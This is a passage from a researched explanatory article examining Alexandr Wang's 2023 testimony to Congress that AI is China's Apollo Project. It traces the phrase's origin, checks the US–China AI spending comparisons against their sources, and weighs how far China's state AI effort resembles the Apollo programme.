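# Alexandr Wang's 2023 testimony that AI is China's Apollo project

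## What did Wang tell Congress, and where did the phrase come from?

On 18 July 2023 Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the data company Scale AI, told a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives that "AI is China's Apollo Project". The Apollo programme was the US government's effort from 1961 to 1972 to land people on the Moon. Wang meant that the Chinese state had committed itself to AI in a similar way, and he wanted Congress to respond with a larger military AI effort. Scale made the comparison to Congress twice more that year, once through a colleague of Wang's and once in a written statement by Wang to a Senate forum. The comparison is an example of race framing, which describes AI development as a contest between countries that one of them will win.

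### Wang and Scale AI

Wang dropped out of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and co-founded Scale in 2016 to help other companies organise and label data, as Stars and Stripes (2023) reported. Most AI models learn from examples, which are often of little use until someone has labelled what is in them. Workers outline the pedestrians and cars in street photographs, for instance, and a model trained on many such pictures learns to find them in new ones. For a chatbot, workers might write good answers to sample questions or pick the better of two answers. In Washington, Wang often used the term "AI-ready" for data that has been collected, labelled and stored so that models can train on it. Scale's early customers included the self-driving programmes at General Motors and Toyota, and by 2023 it also worked for OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft and the Pentagon. Semafor's *The 26-year-old CEO who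 became Washington's AI whisperer* (2023), a profile from the month before the hearing, described Wang as already a familiar figure in the capital, with hawkish views on China.

Wang gave the subcommittee personal reasons for his interest in defence. He grew up near Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico, where his parents worked as physicists on atomic bomb technology. In 2019, he visited China at an investor's invitation. He said he saw rapid progress there in facial recognition and other computer vision (software that interprets images), and saw the state use it for surveillance and repression.

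Wang had made most of his case before the hearing. In a November 2022 essay, *The AI War and How to Win It*, he argued that AI would disrupt warfare, that China was outpacing the United States and that Washington had to start acting. BNN Bloomberg reported that he made much the same argument at a summit Scale organised for government officials.

### The hearing of 18 July 2023

Wang testified before the House Armed Services Subcommittee on Cyber, Information Technologies, and Innovation. Its chairman was Mike Gallagher, a Wisconsin Republican, and its ranking Democrat was Ro Khanna of California. Gallagher opened by saying that if the Chinese Communist Party won the competition in AI, it would probably use the technology to perfect a surveillance state and export the model. There were two other witnesses. Klon Kitchen of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, submitted a written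 statement titled *AI Is a National Security Lifeline* (2023). Haniyeh Mahmoudian, an AI ethicist at the software company DataRobot, wanted the military to adopt AI faster, but with governance rules and human oversight in place.

The official transcript, the House Armed Services Committee's *Man and Machine* (2024), contains Wang's opening statement. He began by saying that the country that integrates new technology into warfighting fastest and most effectively wins. If the United States lost on AI, he said, it would risk ceding influence, technological leadership and democracy to adversaries like China. As evidence that China understood this, he described his trip and quoted President Xi Jinping on the need to march in the front ranks of AI research. He also said that China was on track to spend roughly three times as much on AI as the US government, that the People's Liberation Army (PLA)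 was investing in drone swarms and adaptive radar, and that China had launched 79 large language models, the kind of model behind ChatGPT, since 2020.

Wang ended the list with "AI is China's Apollo Project." He gave no source for the line and did not explain it. He moved straight on to the importance of data, Scale's products and what Congress should do. No member asked him about the comparison in the ninety minutes that followed, though TIME quoted it in its report of the hearing.

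Wang's answer to the Chinese effort was AI Overmatch, his name both for a decisive US military lead in AI and for a five-part plan to reach it:

- Investment came first. He asked Congress to spend more on AI, arguing that even a record request in the president's 2024 budget left the United States far behind China.
- "Data supremacy" meant saving and labelling what the Pentagon already recorded. Wang said the department created more than 22 terabytes a day and wasted most of it, because staff overwrote the hard drives or left them in closets. He backed a central repository, which the law already required the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) to set up, and he wanted every service to feed it.
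- Test and evaluation means checking before deployment that an AI system is reliable and follows set rules. Wang wanted it to become a standard step in Pentagon purchasing, with the department's existing ethical principles for AI as the rules.
- Pathfinder projects are funded military programmes meant to show what AI can do on one problem. Wang said that none had begun since Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to analyse drone footage, and he asked Congress to authorise and fund new ones.
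- Workforce training was the last part. He asked for rapid AI training across the department, and offered as a model Scale's own centre in St. Louis, with more than 300 jobs ranging from entry-level labellers to engineers.

Wang's plan lacked detail in places. William Keating, a Massachusetts Democrat, asked for suggestions on how to buy AI faster, and Matt Gaetz, a Florida Republican, asked for the core principles of a testing regime. Wang did name two Pentagon offices whose fast purchasing methods he would expand. But in the published record, his written follow-up to each congressman is a single sentence that amounts to a promise to work on the matter.

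### What Wang said about American advantages

Wang was much less alarming under questioning than in his opening statement. When Gallagher asked him to compare the two countries' strengths, he listed American ones. He said that the most talented AI scientists preferred to work in the United States, and that the transformer (the network design behind modern language models), GPT-4 and ChatGPT were all American inventions. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, was American too. The US armed forces also had the largest fleet of military hardware in the world, and if the Pentagon organised the data from that fleet, it could build what Wang called a "pretty insurmountable data advantage". He told Khanna that China's surveillance of its own citizens would be of very limited help in catching up, because military models need military data.

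I would treat the data claim with some caution.

Wang said that the Pentagon generated orders of magnitude more data than the PLA, but he cited nothing for the PLA's output. He told the subcommittee six times that morning that the Pentagon generated 22 terabytes a day. In his December statement, he gave the same number as the output of a single Air Force activity, processing intelligence and surveillance material, as of 2017. The figure was therefore probably too low for the whole Pentagon, though a higher total would help his argument.

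Keating asked whether privacy protections put a democracy at a disadvantage. Wang argued the opposite. He said the United States had "clearly raced ahead" in language models, and that China would probably suppress much of the technology because its output is impossible to censor. Beijing had recently issued rules requiring AI to adhere to socialist values. Wang was more pessimistic about computer vision, where he said China had taken techniques invented in America and used government money to overtake their inventors. He called the military use of language models "a jump ball". His best evidence that a state-led push could succeed therefore came from an older generation of AI than language models, which he expected the Chinese state to hold back.

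Kitchen's view had shifted in the same direction. He told the members that a year earlier he would have said China had the advantage in data and the two countries were even in hardware. By July 2023, he thought that language models and US limits on chip exports might be shifting the competition back in America's favor. Wang also agreed with Richard McCormick, a Georgia Republican, that private American investment in AI was enormous, but he maintained his point about military spending.

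### Nuclear weapons and general intelligence

Wang referred to the atomic bomb more often than to the Moon. Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat, pressed him on the comparison, saying that very few countries had ever managed to build nuclear weapons and that he doubted AI would stay in so few hands. Wang replied that AI would have a similar impact to nuclear weapons but was likely to be ubiquitous. Armed forces can use it in everything they do, not just in one weapon, and the United Arab Emirates had just released a language model, Falcon 40B, for anyone to download. Wang thought military data would still set countries apart. Kitchen added that private companies were developing AI overwhelmingly for commercial purposes, "unlike nukes", so the underlying technology spreads immediately.

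Khanna later asked whether AI needed something like the clearances that restrict access to nuclear technology. Wang answered that existing secrecy rules already cover any model trained on classified data, and he was unsure whether the government needed to add to them.

Khanna also brought up artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with humanlike general intelligence, which Elon Musk had told him and Gallagher was five to six years away. Wang called AGI an ill-defined concept, noted that the systems of the day had trouble even with basic maths, and said it should not meaningfully affect economic or military planning. He thought predicting timelines was often a way to distract from the more important conversation about present technology. Kitchen and Mahmoudian both called Musk's timeline aspirational. Wang's answer is slightly at odds with his Apollo comparison, because Apollo had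 one fixed destination and he was rejecting AGI, the most obvious equivalent for AI.

### The article in The Diplomat

The phrase goes back to a March 2023 article in The Diplomat, *The Future of State-Sponsored AI Research in China*. The magazine's index page, *China artificial intelligence*, lists the author as Shaoshan Liu, a robotics engineer and entrepreneur. AIRS, a research institute in Shenzhen, describes him in its profile *Dr. Shaoshan Liu* as its director of embodied AI (AI for robots and other machines that act in the physical world).

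Liu began with China's weakness in AI. He wrote that GPT-4 came out of more than a decade of fundamental research and tens of billions of dollars from American technology companies. DeepMind and OpenAI could do that research because their sponsors did not rush them to make money. Baidu, Tencent and Alibaba also had AI laboratories, but had founded them to raise profits, and many of their researchers spent their time advising business units on revenue. None had produced anything comparable to ChatGPT. Chinese companies rushed into the field only after ChatGPT had shown that it could earn money.

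According to Liu, Chinese firms had always looked to the state to pay for technological leaps. The government had supported electric vehicles through subsidies and incentives. For AI, it had chosen to sponsor research directly, through regional laboratories backed by city governments, and to leave the last commercial steps to companies. Liu asked whether the state would merge the laboratories into a national system or turn them into state-owned enterprises. He treated the effort's success as uncertain, but wrote that if it succeeded, China would be ready for a less globalised world.

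He wrote only in his final paragraph that "state-sponsored AI research is China's Apollo Program". He explained that Apollo had contributed to the end of the Cold War, and concluded that AI research would be pivotal for China and "hence too important to leave in private hands".

Liu had compared only state-sponsored Chinese AI research with Apollo, and had set it apart from the commercial work of Chinese companies. Wang's spoken version, "AI is China's Apollo Project," dropped that distinction and covered all Chinese AI. Wang also used the comparison for a different purpose. Liu was writing about industrial policy and self-reliance, and his article does not discuss military AI. Liu also credited the American lead to long-term private investment, which is an odd basis for asking Congress to spend more, although Wang could fairly reply that private companies were not training their models on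 military data.

### The phrase in September and December 2023

On 20 September John Brennan, who ran Scale's public sector business, testified before a subcommittee of the House Judiciary Committee on intellectual property and competition with China. In his written testimony, *Statement by John Brennan, Ph.D* (2023), he was more careful than Wang had been. He limited the claim to "state-sponsored AI development", wrote that it "has been referred to as" China's "Apollo Project", and cited The Diplomat in a footnote. But Liu had written "Program", while Wang had said "Project" in July, so Brennan quoted his own chief executive's wording and credited it to the magazine.

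Wang appeared again on 6 December, at the AI Insight Forum on national security. It was one of nine forums that Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, convened with three colleagues. The senators explained in *Driving U.S. Innovation in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that they designed the forums to complement committee hearings and moderated them themselves. In *Written Statement by Alexandr Wang* (2023), Wang used "AI is China's Apollo Project" as a section heading, and this time he quoted Liu.

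Wang quoted Liu out of order. The final paragraph of Liu's article opens with the Apollo sentence, continues with a sentence on the space race, and closes with the sentence about private hands. Wang put the closing sentence first and joined it to the Apollo sentence with an ellipsis, which readers would normally take to mean that the words ran in that order. The new order makes the Apollo sentence Liu's conclusion, though it does not reverse his meaning. More importantly, Wang introduced the quotation by writing that China was prioritising its AI programmes "because" of what followed, which presented a commentator's interpretation as the Chinese government's motive. Liu had quoted no Chinese official making the comparison.

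The December statement also differs from the July testimony in its tone on language models. Wang still put the United States ahead, but he now described China as a fast follower, with 130 models and a newly released open-source model that its makers called best in class. He did not repeat his July argument that censorship would hold China back. On computer vision, he wrote that Chinese teams had taken first, second, fourth and fifth place in a 2022 contest on aerial images. In September, Brennan had reported that Chinese teams took first, second, third and fifth in the same contest. Both cited the same web page, a leaderboard for COCO, a test built on everyday photographs.

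Of the five parts of AI Overmatch, Wang kept investment, data, and test and evaluation, and he attached sums to them:

| Purpose | Amount Wang asked Congress to prioritise |
|---|---|
| AI-ready datasets across the federal government | $500 million, of which $300 million for the Pentagon |
| Test and evaluation of AI | $100 million |
| Putting AI into use in the armed forces | $200 million for each military service |

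If he meant the Pentagon's five services, the requests come to $1.6 billion. He argued that timing was as much a problem as the amount. The Pentagon starts work on a budget about 18 months before the president releases it, so it had settled its 2024 request before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and the request contained no money specifically for language models. Wang asked Congress to tie funding to current technology and to move the Pentagon beyond short pilot programmes. He also proposed a target of making all Pentagon data AI-ready within ten years, and a law requiring tests that are more rigorous for riskier uses.

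The forum was separate from the Senate Armed Services Committee, and Wang does not appear to have testified before that committee in 2023. The committee's cybersecurity subcommittee held a hearing on military AI on 19 April. The Senate Armed Services Committee's *Hearing to Receive Testimony on the State of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) lists the witnesses as Jason Matheny of the RAND Corporation, Shyam Sankar of the software company Palantir and Josh Lospinoso of the security company Shift5. Sankar made a plea similar to Wang's and drew a parallel with the Apollo years. He told the senators that the US government bought 95 per cent of all integrated circuits in the late 1960s, and he wanted it to become the same kind of first and largest customer for AI.

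## Was China outspending the United States on AI?

China was probably not outspending the United States on AI, based on the evidence available in 2023. Wang's case to Congress rested on the claims that China was spending three times as much on AI as the US government and that the PLA was putting about ten times as large a share of its budget into AI as the Pentagon. The first ratio compares expected AI spending by all buyers in China, including banks and shops, with a budget request for US federal agencies. The arithmetic behind the second is roughly right, but only the Chinese figure includes drones and other autonomous machines.

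### The "three times" claim

In July, Wang gave the subcommittee the ratio but not the figures behind it, which Scale supplied later. In September, Brennan compared $14.75 billion of Chinese spending in 2023 with the $5.5 billion in President Biden's budget request for 2024, and Wang used the same figures in December. The Chinese figure is 2.7 times the American one, or roughly three times.

Brennan's footnote for the Chinese figure cites *China's AI market spending to cover 10% of world total in 2023*, a short article from CGTN, China's state-run international broadcaster. The $14.75 billion was a forecast by International Data Corporation (IDC), a market research firm, for the whole Chinese AI market, including both private and public spending.

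A month earlier, IDC had published *Worldwide Spending on AI-Centric Systems Forecast to Reach $154 Billion in 2023* (2023), which counted software, hardware and services for systems that would not work without their AI component. IDC expected banks and retailers to spend the most, and the largest uses included automated customer service and sales recommendations. A Chinese bank that bought a customer service chatbot would therefore add to the $14.75 billion. So would a ministry that bought AI, but neither CGTN nor IDC gave a separate figure for the Chinese government.

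IDC, which measured both countries in the same way, also expected the United States to account for more than half of the world total, or more than $77 billion. That was about five times China's figure. IDC ranked China third, with the slowest growth rate, at 20.6 per cent a year.

The $5.5 billion is a rough total of what the president had requested for AI, which Congress had not yet approved. Both statements cite a web page by the law firm Pillsbury that lists the request by agency but gives no total. The items add up to about $5.3 billion, and several are given as "more than" a round number, so $5.5 billion is a reasonable estimate. The largest item is $1.8 billion for the Pentagon. The Energy Department's $730 million also covers "other projects" besides AI.

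In July, Wang first said that "China" was on track to spend three times as much as "the U.S. Government". This was not strictly false, but it was lopsided because it compared a country with a government. In September, Brennan wrongly called the $14.75 billion "the Chinese government's investment", even though the title of the article he cited includes the words "market spending". In December, Wang wrote that China's "government is on track to spend $14.75 billion" and dropped the reference to CGTN. The only footnote to that comparison leads to Pillsbury's page on the US budget, so a senator who followed it would have found nothing about China.

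Wang had already become less precise about the American side of the comparison in July. Later in his opening statement, he said "the U.S. is still spending three times less than China". He had just mentioned the president's budget, so he probably meant government money, but he no longer said so. TIME reported that China was spending three times more than "the U.S.", and Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* repeated the warning in that form. By IDC's figures, that version is wrong by more than a factor of ten.

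### The $70 billion precedent

People in Washington had made the same mistake before. In 2018, VeraLinn Jamieson, a US Air Force general, estimated that total spending on AI systems in China was $12 billion in 2017 and would reach at least $70 billion by 2020. According to MIT Technology Review, the $70 billion figure then circulated in Washington as a projection of Chinese government spending.

Acharya and Arnold (2019), in *Chinese Public AI R&D Spending*, a paper for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), traced the $70 billion figure to Jamieson's speech. She had not mentioned public spending or research, and nobody had published the method behind her estimate. Commentators added those details, and one article in The Hill compared the figure with the $4 billion that the Pentagon planned to spend on AI research. Jamieson's estimate was for 2020, and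 it looks far too high even as a total for the whole country, since IDC forecast less than $15 billion for 2023. She may have been using a much wider definition of AI spending.

Acharya and Arnold then made their own estimate of what the Chinese state spent on AI research and development. They began with the finance ministry's accounts for 2018, which show about $63 billion of civilian research spending. To find the share that went to AI, they looked at two large funding programmes whose project descriptions were public. AI made up about 1 to 3 per cent of basic research and 3 to 10 per cent of applied research and development. After adding a very rough allowance for the military, they estimated a total of $2.0 billion to $8.4 billion.

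Acharya and Arnold had very low confidence in their exact figures, but were much more confident that the Chinese government was not spending tens of billions a year. For comparison, they noted that the United States planned to spend nearly $1 billion on civilian AI research and $4 billion at the Pentagon in 2020. The two governments were therefore spending similar amounts, and Acharya and Arnold concluded that China's "probably isn't dramatically outspending" America's.

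This matches Wang's claim much more closely than the IDC figure does, because it compares one government with another. But it was five years out of date when he testified, and Chinese state spending may well have grown by then. In late 2019, a US government commission led by Eric Schmidt, formerly of Google, had already declared that China was investing more in AI than the United States, according to the South China Morning Post's *China may be spending far less on AI research than previously thought*.

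### McCormick's question

Richard McCormick, a member of the subcommittee, asked how the two countries compared once the missing private money was added to government spending. He first said that private investment gave the United States a huge advantage and that China had no private industry to match it, according to the House Armed Services Committee's transcript. The second claim was an overstatement, since Alibaba and Tencent are private companies.

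Wang agreed that American private investment was "an incredible sum" but did not give a total for either country. He turned to military uses of AI and said "that is where China is investing 3X more". About half an hour earlier, the same multiple had referred to China's spending compared with that of the entire US government. Wang had also presented a much smaller gap in military spending the month before, at Scale's summit for officials. BNN Bloomberg reported that his presentation put the PLA's AI spending in 2020 at $1.6 billion or more and the Pentagon's at roughly $1.3 billion. On those figures, the PLA spent about 1.2 times as much as the Pentagon.

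Wang then told McCormick that the PLA spent 1 to 2 per cent of its budget on AI and the Pentagon 0.1 to 0.2 per cent. Ro Khanna had mentioned this tenfold gap in his opening remarks and correctly described it as a percentage of each military budget. Later in the hearing, Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, treated the gap in budget shares as a gap in the amounts spent when she asked what could go wrong if China was outspending the United States by a factor of at least three, and sometimes ten. Kitchen and Wang both answered her, but neither corrected the error.

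### The "ten times" claim

Wang's December statement cites *Harnessed Lightning* (2021), a study of PLA purchasing by Ryan Fedasiuk, Jennifer Melot and Ben Murphy of CSET, for the tenfold ratio. The study used procurement records that PLA units and state-owned defence companies published between April and November 2020. The records included 18,354 public notices of equipment contracts, some for ordinary goods such as toilet seats and ball bearings.

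The researchers searched the notices for 14 keywords, including "intelligent", "unmanned", "algorithm" and "robot". They discarded false matches, such as contracts for military education that contained the word "learning", and kept 343 contracts, or 1.9 per cent of the total. They applied that percentage to the PLA's equipment budget, which was $86 billion, or about 41 per cent of China's official defence budget of $209 billion. The result was $1.6 billion.

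CSET calls this figure a minimum because purchase notices miss most research money and the most expensive AI projects are probably secret. But the method could also overestimate spending. The 1.9 per cent is a share of the number of contracts, not of their value, and AI contracts may be smaller than average. The 205 with a listed price totalled only about $49 million. The calculation also uses the 2021 budget of $209 billion, although the contracts date from 2020. Using the 2020 budget of about $178 billion gives $1.4 billion.

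The researchers took their upper figure, $2.7 billion, from an earlier paper by Acharya and Arnold, who had found $44.8 billion of science spending that the Chinese finance ministry did not explain. Acharya and Arnold assumed that all of it was military, though they thought this highly unlikely. They also assumed that 60 per cent of it paid for research and development, and that at most a tenth of that portion was for AI.

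For the Pentagon, CSET relied on other analysts' readings of the 2020 budget, which put AI spending at $0.8 billion to $1.3 billion. The Pentagon's whole budget that year was about $693 billion. Wang's percentages follow from these numbers:

- For the PLA, $1.6 billion to $2.7 billion out of $178 billion is 0.9 to 1.5 per cent.
- For the Pentagon, $0.8 billion to $1.3 billion out of $693 billion is 0.12 to 0.19 per cent.

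The PLA's share is about eight times the Pentagon's whether one compares the low estimates or the high ones. Comparing a low estimate with a high one gives anything from five to thirteen times, so "ten times" is a fair rounding. But most of the gap comes from the size of the Pentagon's budget, which was almost four times the PLA's. If the two budgets had been equal, the same spending would have made the PLA's share only about twice the Pentagon's. In dollars, the PLA spent between 1.2 and 3.4 times as much as the Pentagon. Wang's "3X" is just possible on these figures, if the PLA's spending matched its high estimate and the Pentagon's was near its low one.

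However, the two dollar figures cover different things. After the Pentagon's range, the CSET researchers mention a further $1.7 billion to $3.5 billion for unmanned and autonomous systems. They explain in a note that most analysts of US spending count autonomy separately from AI, whereas their own keyword search for the PLA covered both. The difference matters a lot because 121 of the 343 Chinese contracts were for intelligent or autonomous vehicles. The researchers often could not tell whether an aircraft flew itself or had a remote pilot.

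Adding autonomy to the American side changes the result:

| Military spending in 2020 | PLA | Pentagon | PLA as a multiple of Pentagon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dollars, autonomy counted for the PLA only | $1.6–2.7 billion | $0.8–1.3 billion | 1.2 to 3.4 |
| Dollars, autonomy counted for both | $1.6–2.7 billion | $2.5–4.8 billion | 0.3 to 1.1 |
| Share of budget, autonomy counted for the PLA only | 0.9–1.5% | 0.12–0.19% | 5 to 13 |
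| Share of budget, autonomy counted for both | 0.9–1.5% | 0.36–0.69% | 1.3 to 4.2 |

Another way to correct the comparison is to remove the 121 vehicle contracts from the Chinese count. That leaves 1.2 per cent of contracts, or about $1 billion, which is within the Pentagon's range for AI alone. Both corrections are crude, but they fit CSET's judgement that PLA investment was "roughly equivalent to that of the U.S. military". Wang quoted two other passages from the CSET study in his December statement, but not this one.

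### The case for Wang's figures

The best argument for Wang is that nobody outside the Chinese government knows what the PLA spends. Its published budget omits several major categories, and CSET's count covers only contracts that the PLA chose to make public. The $1.6 billion is for equipment and the $2.7 billion is for research, and together they come to $4.3 billion, close to the top of the Pentagon's range with autonomy included. The South China Morning Post reasonably read the study as showing that the PLA could be spending as much as the United States or more.

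Military budgets may also understate what the PLA gets. CSET found that most of the PLA's AI suppliers were private technology companies founded after 2010, many of which had received state money, staff or equipment. Some of the cost of developing their products would therefore not appear in defence accounts. The Pentagon also buys from commercial firms, but the Chinese state has more ways of paying for such work indirectly. Acharya and Arnold thought that state-backed investment funds might have put $2 billion to $8 billion into AI businesses in 2018. Adding that to their research estimate gives an upper bound of about $16 billion, slightly above the figure Scale wrongly attributed to the Chinese government. They stressed that this upper bound depended on very generous assumptions, and that a fair comparison would have to include American venture capital too.

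The share of a budget spent on AI gives some indication of priorities. Even with autonomy counted on both sides, the PLA appears to have devoted a larger part of its money to AI than the Pentagon did. Defense One (2023) reported in the week of the hearing that China was directing more of its AI research into defence, while American technology companies concentrated on consumer products. It quoted a former senior Pentagon official as saying that China "will be able to outspend us if they choose to do so". That supports a warning about the future better than it supports Wang's claim that China was already spending three times as much. A budget share is also a poor guide to military strength. If the Pentagon bought another aircraft carrier, its AI share would fall even though it had just as much AI as before.

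### Spending since 2023

American companies now far outspend Chinese ones on AI. Kyle Chan told a House committee in April 2026 that Alibaba, one of China's largest AI companies, planned to invest over $53 billion in AI across three years, or about $18 billion a year. Microsoft spent about $80 billion on AI infrastructure and equipment in 2025. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together planned to spend $650 billion in 2026. These figures are mostly plans by individual companies, while IDC's are national totals, but the remaining Chinese firms could not plausibly spend enough to close the gap.

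China looks stronger when only state funding is counted. Stanley (2026), the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told the subcommittee that had heard Wang's testimony that the Chinese state had invested an estimated $150 billion to $300 billion in the energy and computing infrastructure behind AI, against tens of billions in coordinated US federal investment. On this measure, China may well have outspent the US government by three times or more. But the estimate covers "recent decades" and includes energy infrastructure, so it can't confirm a claim about AI spending in 2023 alone. Stanley also reported that American private investment in AI infrastructure exceeded $400 billion in 2025, more than the highest estimate for decades of Chinese state investment.

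The Pentagon has been spending more too. According to Transformer, its AI request rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. *Pentagon spreads autonomy funding across 348 budget lines in FY-26 request* (Sherman, 2025) found $13.4 billion for autonomy in the 2026 request. That is nearly four times the highest estimate for 2020, though the new total includes remotely operated systems and the two counts may differ in other ways. The $13.4 billion is not directly comparable to the PLA's $1.6 billion, which is six years old and came from a different kind of source.

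*China's Military AI Wish List*, published by CSET in February 2026, examines thousands of requests for proposals that the PLA issued in 2023 and 2024. These requests show what the PLA wanted to buy, but not what it paid. CSET's 2026 page *The AI race* lists a study of 2,857 AI-related defence contract awards from the same two years, or about 119 a month, compared with 43 a month in the 2020 sample. Chinese military buying of AI has probably grown a good deal, but the researchers may have selected contracts differently for the two samples, and a count of contracts cannot show whether the PLA now spends more than the Pentagon.

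## Does China's AI effort resemble the Apollo programme?

China's AI effort resembles the Apollo programme only loosely. The Chinese state has made AI a national priority, set a target date of 2030 and put a lot of public money into it. But the effort has many goals, no equivalent of NASA and no obvious endpoint, and private companies built most of its best-known models.

### What Apollo was

On 25 May 1961 President John F. Kennedy asked Congress to commit the United States to landing a man on the Moon and returning him safely by the end of the decade. Six weeks earlier, the Soviet cosmonaut Yuri Gagarin had become the first human in space. NASA, the civilian space agency, ran the programme, chose the design and paid the private contractors who did much of the building. In 1962 it compared several ways of reaching the Moon and chose one in which a small lander separates from a larger craft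 in lunar orbit. Apollo 11 landed on 20 July 1969, and the last crew left the Moon in December 1972.

*A Higher-Fidelity Cost Analysis of Project Apollo* (Dreier, 2020) gives NASA's official figure for the cost as $25.4 billion in the dollars of the time. The Planetary Society, a space advocacy group, puts the cost at $264 billion in 2019 dollars, or $288 billion with the Gemini flights and robotic probes that prepared the way. At the peak in 1966, NASA received about 4.4 per cent of the federal budget, CBS News reported in *Apollo 11* (2019). A programme that took the same share of the American economy in 2019 as Apollo did in its day would have cost about $700 billion.

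These features suggest five tests for Wang's comparison: whether China's AI effort has a single goal, a deadline, central direction, mostly public funding, and an endpoint that everyone could recognise.

### Goals, deadlines and a finish

The document closest to Kennedy's speech is the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, which China's cabinet, the State Council, issued in July 2017. The English text in DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017) sets out three steps:

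| Year | Aim | Core AI industry | Related industries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Keep pace with the most advanced countries | over 150 billion yuan | over 1 trillion yuan |
| 2025 | Lead the world in some technologies and applications | over 400 billion yuan | over 5 trillion yuan |
| 2030 | Become the world's "primary AI innovation center" | over 1 trillion yuan | over 10 trillion yuan |

China therefore has a deadline but many goals. The State Council wanted better AI theory, chips and software, as well as AI in factories, farms, hospitals, courts, pensions and national defence. Anyone can check the industry figures, but they are ordinary targets of economic planning. The headline aim for 2030 is much harder to check than those figures or a Moon landing, because the plan includes no measure of which country is the "primary" centre, and American and Chinese officials could both claim that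 title.

China's target dates for AI have also moved later. In August 2025, the State Council issued its "AI Plus" policy, which promotes AI in science, industry, consumer goods, public services and government, with milestones in 2027, 2030 and 2035. The five-year plan of March 2026 gives AI far more prominence than the previous one. In DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute counted 52 mentions of AI, up from six in the 2021 plan. The increase is evidence of commitment, but to a general-purpose technology that governments can keep improving and spreading indefinitely.

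### Who directs the work?

The 2017 plan had a high-level party and government group coordinate policy, and put an implementation office inside the science ministry. Neither was equivalent to NASA, which had its own engineers and a budget for the whole task. Under "Market-Dominant", one of the plan's basic principles, companies choose the technical route, while the government plans, supports and regulates.

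The plan did include an AI "megaproject". According to the sceptical speaker in ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question*, a piece written as a debate, the megaproject spent only about $300 million, spread over dozens of small research projects. Apollo cost roughly a thousand times as much.

Much of the state's research effort went instead to the regional laboratories that Liu had compared with Apollo in The Diplomat. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) opened in 2018. The Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI), the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Shenzhen's International Digital Economy Academy (IDEA) followed in 2020. Three years after Liu wondered whether the state would merge them, their leaders still had different ideas about how to build advanced AI, as *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* (Qian, 2026) shows. BAAI favours "world models",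 which predict how an environment will change when a machine acts in it. BIGAI's dean emphasises emotions and values learned from people, and the director in Shanghai places robots at the last stage of development. NASA also had competing ideas about how to reach the Moon, but it chose one and carried it out.

Beijing also influences private companies, mostly through incentives. Charles Sun of the Yale School of Management wrote in the DigiChina forum that the government makes its preferred choices cheaper rather than telling companies which models to develop or which chips to use. The finance ministry has proposed a 20 per cent price advantage for domestic products in government purchasing, and subsidies have reportedly halved electricity costs for some data centres that use Chinese chips. Ben Murphy of CSET added that the 2026 plan gives leading companies more freedom to choose their technical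 approach, even on state-funded projects.

Local governments have their own priorities. Beijing judges regional leaders on jobs, tax revenue, innovation and social stability, according to *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, an account of China's main AI conference by Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026). Some results have been wasteful. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China told DigiChina that local governments had raced to build data centres, often without regard for demand, and that the 2026 plan reasserts central control over where they are built.

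The central government can still overrule companies. After Washington relaxed export controls on Nvidia's H200 chips, Beijing limited imports to favour its own chip industry, although Chinese AI developers were short of computing power. Beijing also encourages companies and universities to help the PLA under military-civil fusion, its policy of sharing technology between civilian organisations and the armed forces. The 2017 plan applies this policy to AI. The state therefore has more power over Chinese AI companies than Washington has over American ones, but it has not used that power to run a single engineering programme.

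### Who pays?

American taxpayers paid for Apollo, but China's AI money comes from several sources. The 2017 plan called for a funding system "guided" by the state and "dominated by the market". An important tool is the government guidance fund, a state-backed fund that buys stakes in companies and tries to attract other investors.

Most of the best-known Chinese models began with private money. *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead* (Triolo and Goodrich, 2018) noted that the technology giants had invested heavily in AI well before the government set its targets. Liang Wenfeng launched DeepSeek in 2023 with money from his hedge fund, according to *Who Owns DeepSeek, The Chinese AI Company?* (Griessel, 2026). Alibaba's planned investment in AI is corporate spending by a listed company.

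On funding, Wang's comparison fits better in 2026 than it did when he testified in 2023, because the state's share has grown. In 2025, state-affiliated investors supplied more than 90 per cent of the capital committed to the Chinese private-equity funds that one data provider tracked, up from just under 79 per cent in 2021, according to Chen (2026) in *How Beijing became China’s biggest tech venture capitalist, from AI to chips*. This figure covers much more than AI, and it rose partly because Western and private Chinese investors withdrew. But DeepSeek has also moved towards state funding. Its latest funding round raised about $15 billion from investors that included the internet company Tencent, the battery maker CATL and, according to The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding*, some of China's most powerful state-backed institutions. Graylin and colleagues describe DeepSeek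 as partly state-owned and say its valuation reflects an expectation that the government will support it.

### Is Beijing aiming for AGI?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the one goal in AI that might be comparable to a Moon landing. Researchers disagree about whether the Chinese leadership is pursuing AGI or mainly wants to spread existing AI through the economy.

The Jamestown Foundation, a think tank, argues in *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* (2025) that Beijing wants AGI. It traces the idea from the 2017 plan, which includes research on general AI models, through the founding of BIGAI with support from Beijing's city government and two ministries. In 2023, the city government published measures that explicitly included exploring new paths to AGI. In April 2025, Xi told the Politburo, the party's top leadership body, to "seize the decisive opportunity"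 in AI. Jamestown concludes that AGI became an explicit national goal with AI Plus.

The evidence for that last step is weak. The passages that Jamestown quotes from the AI Plus policy concern scientific models, software agents and new kinds of business, which the think tank calls "AGI-adjacent", but none of them mentions AGI. The local measures are better evidence, but a city government cannot commit the whole country. Even Jamestown writes that China's pursuit of AGI is "not a quixotic moonshot", because the leadership treats research and practical use as parts of one strategy.

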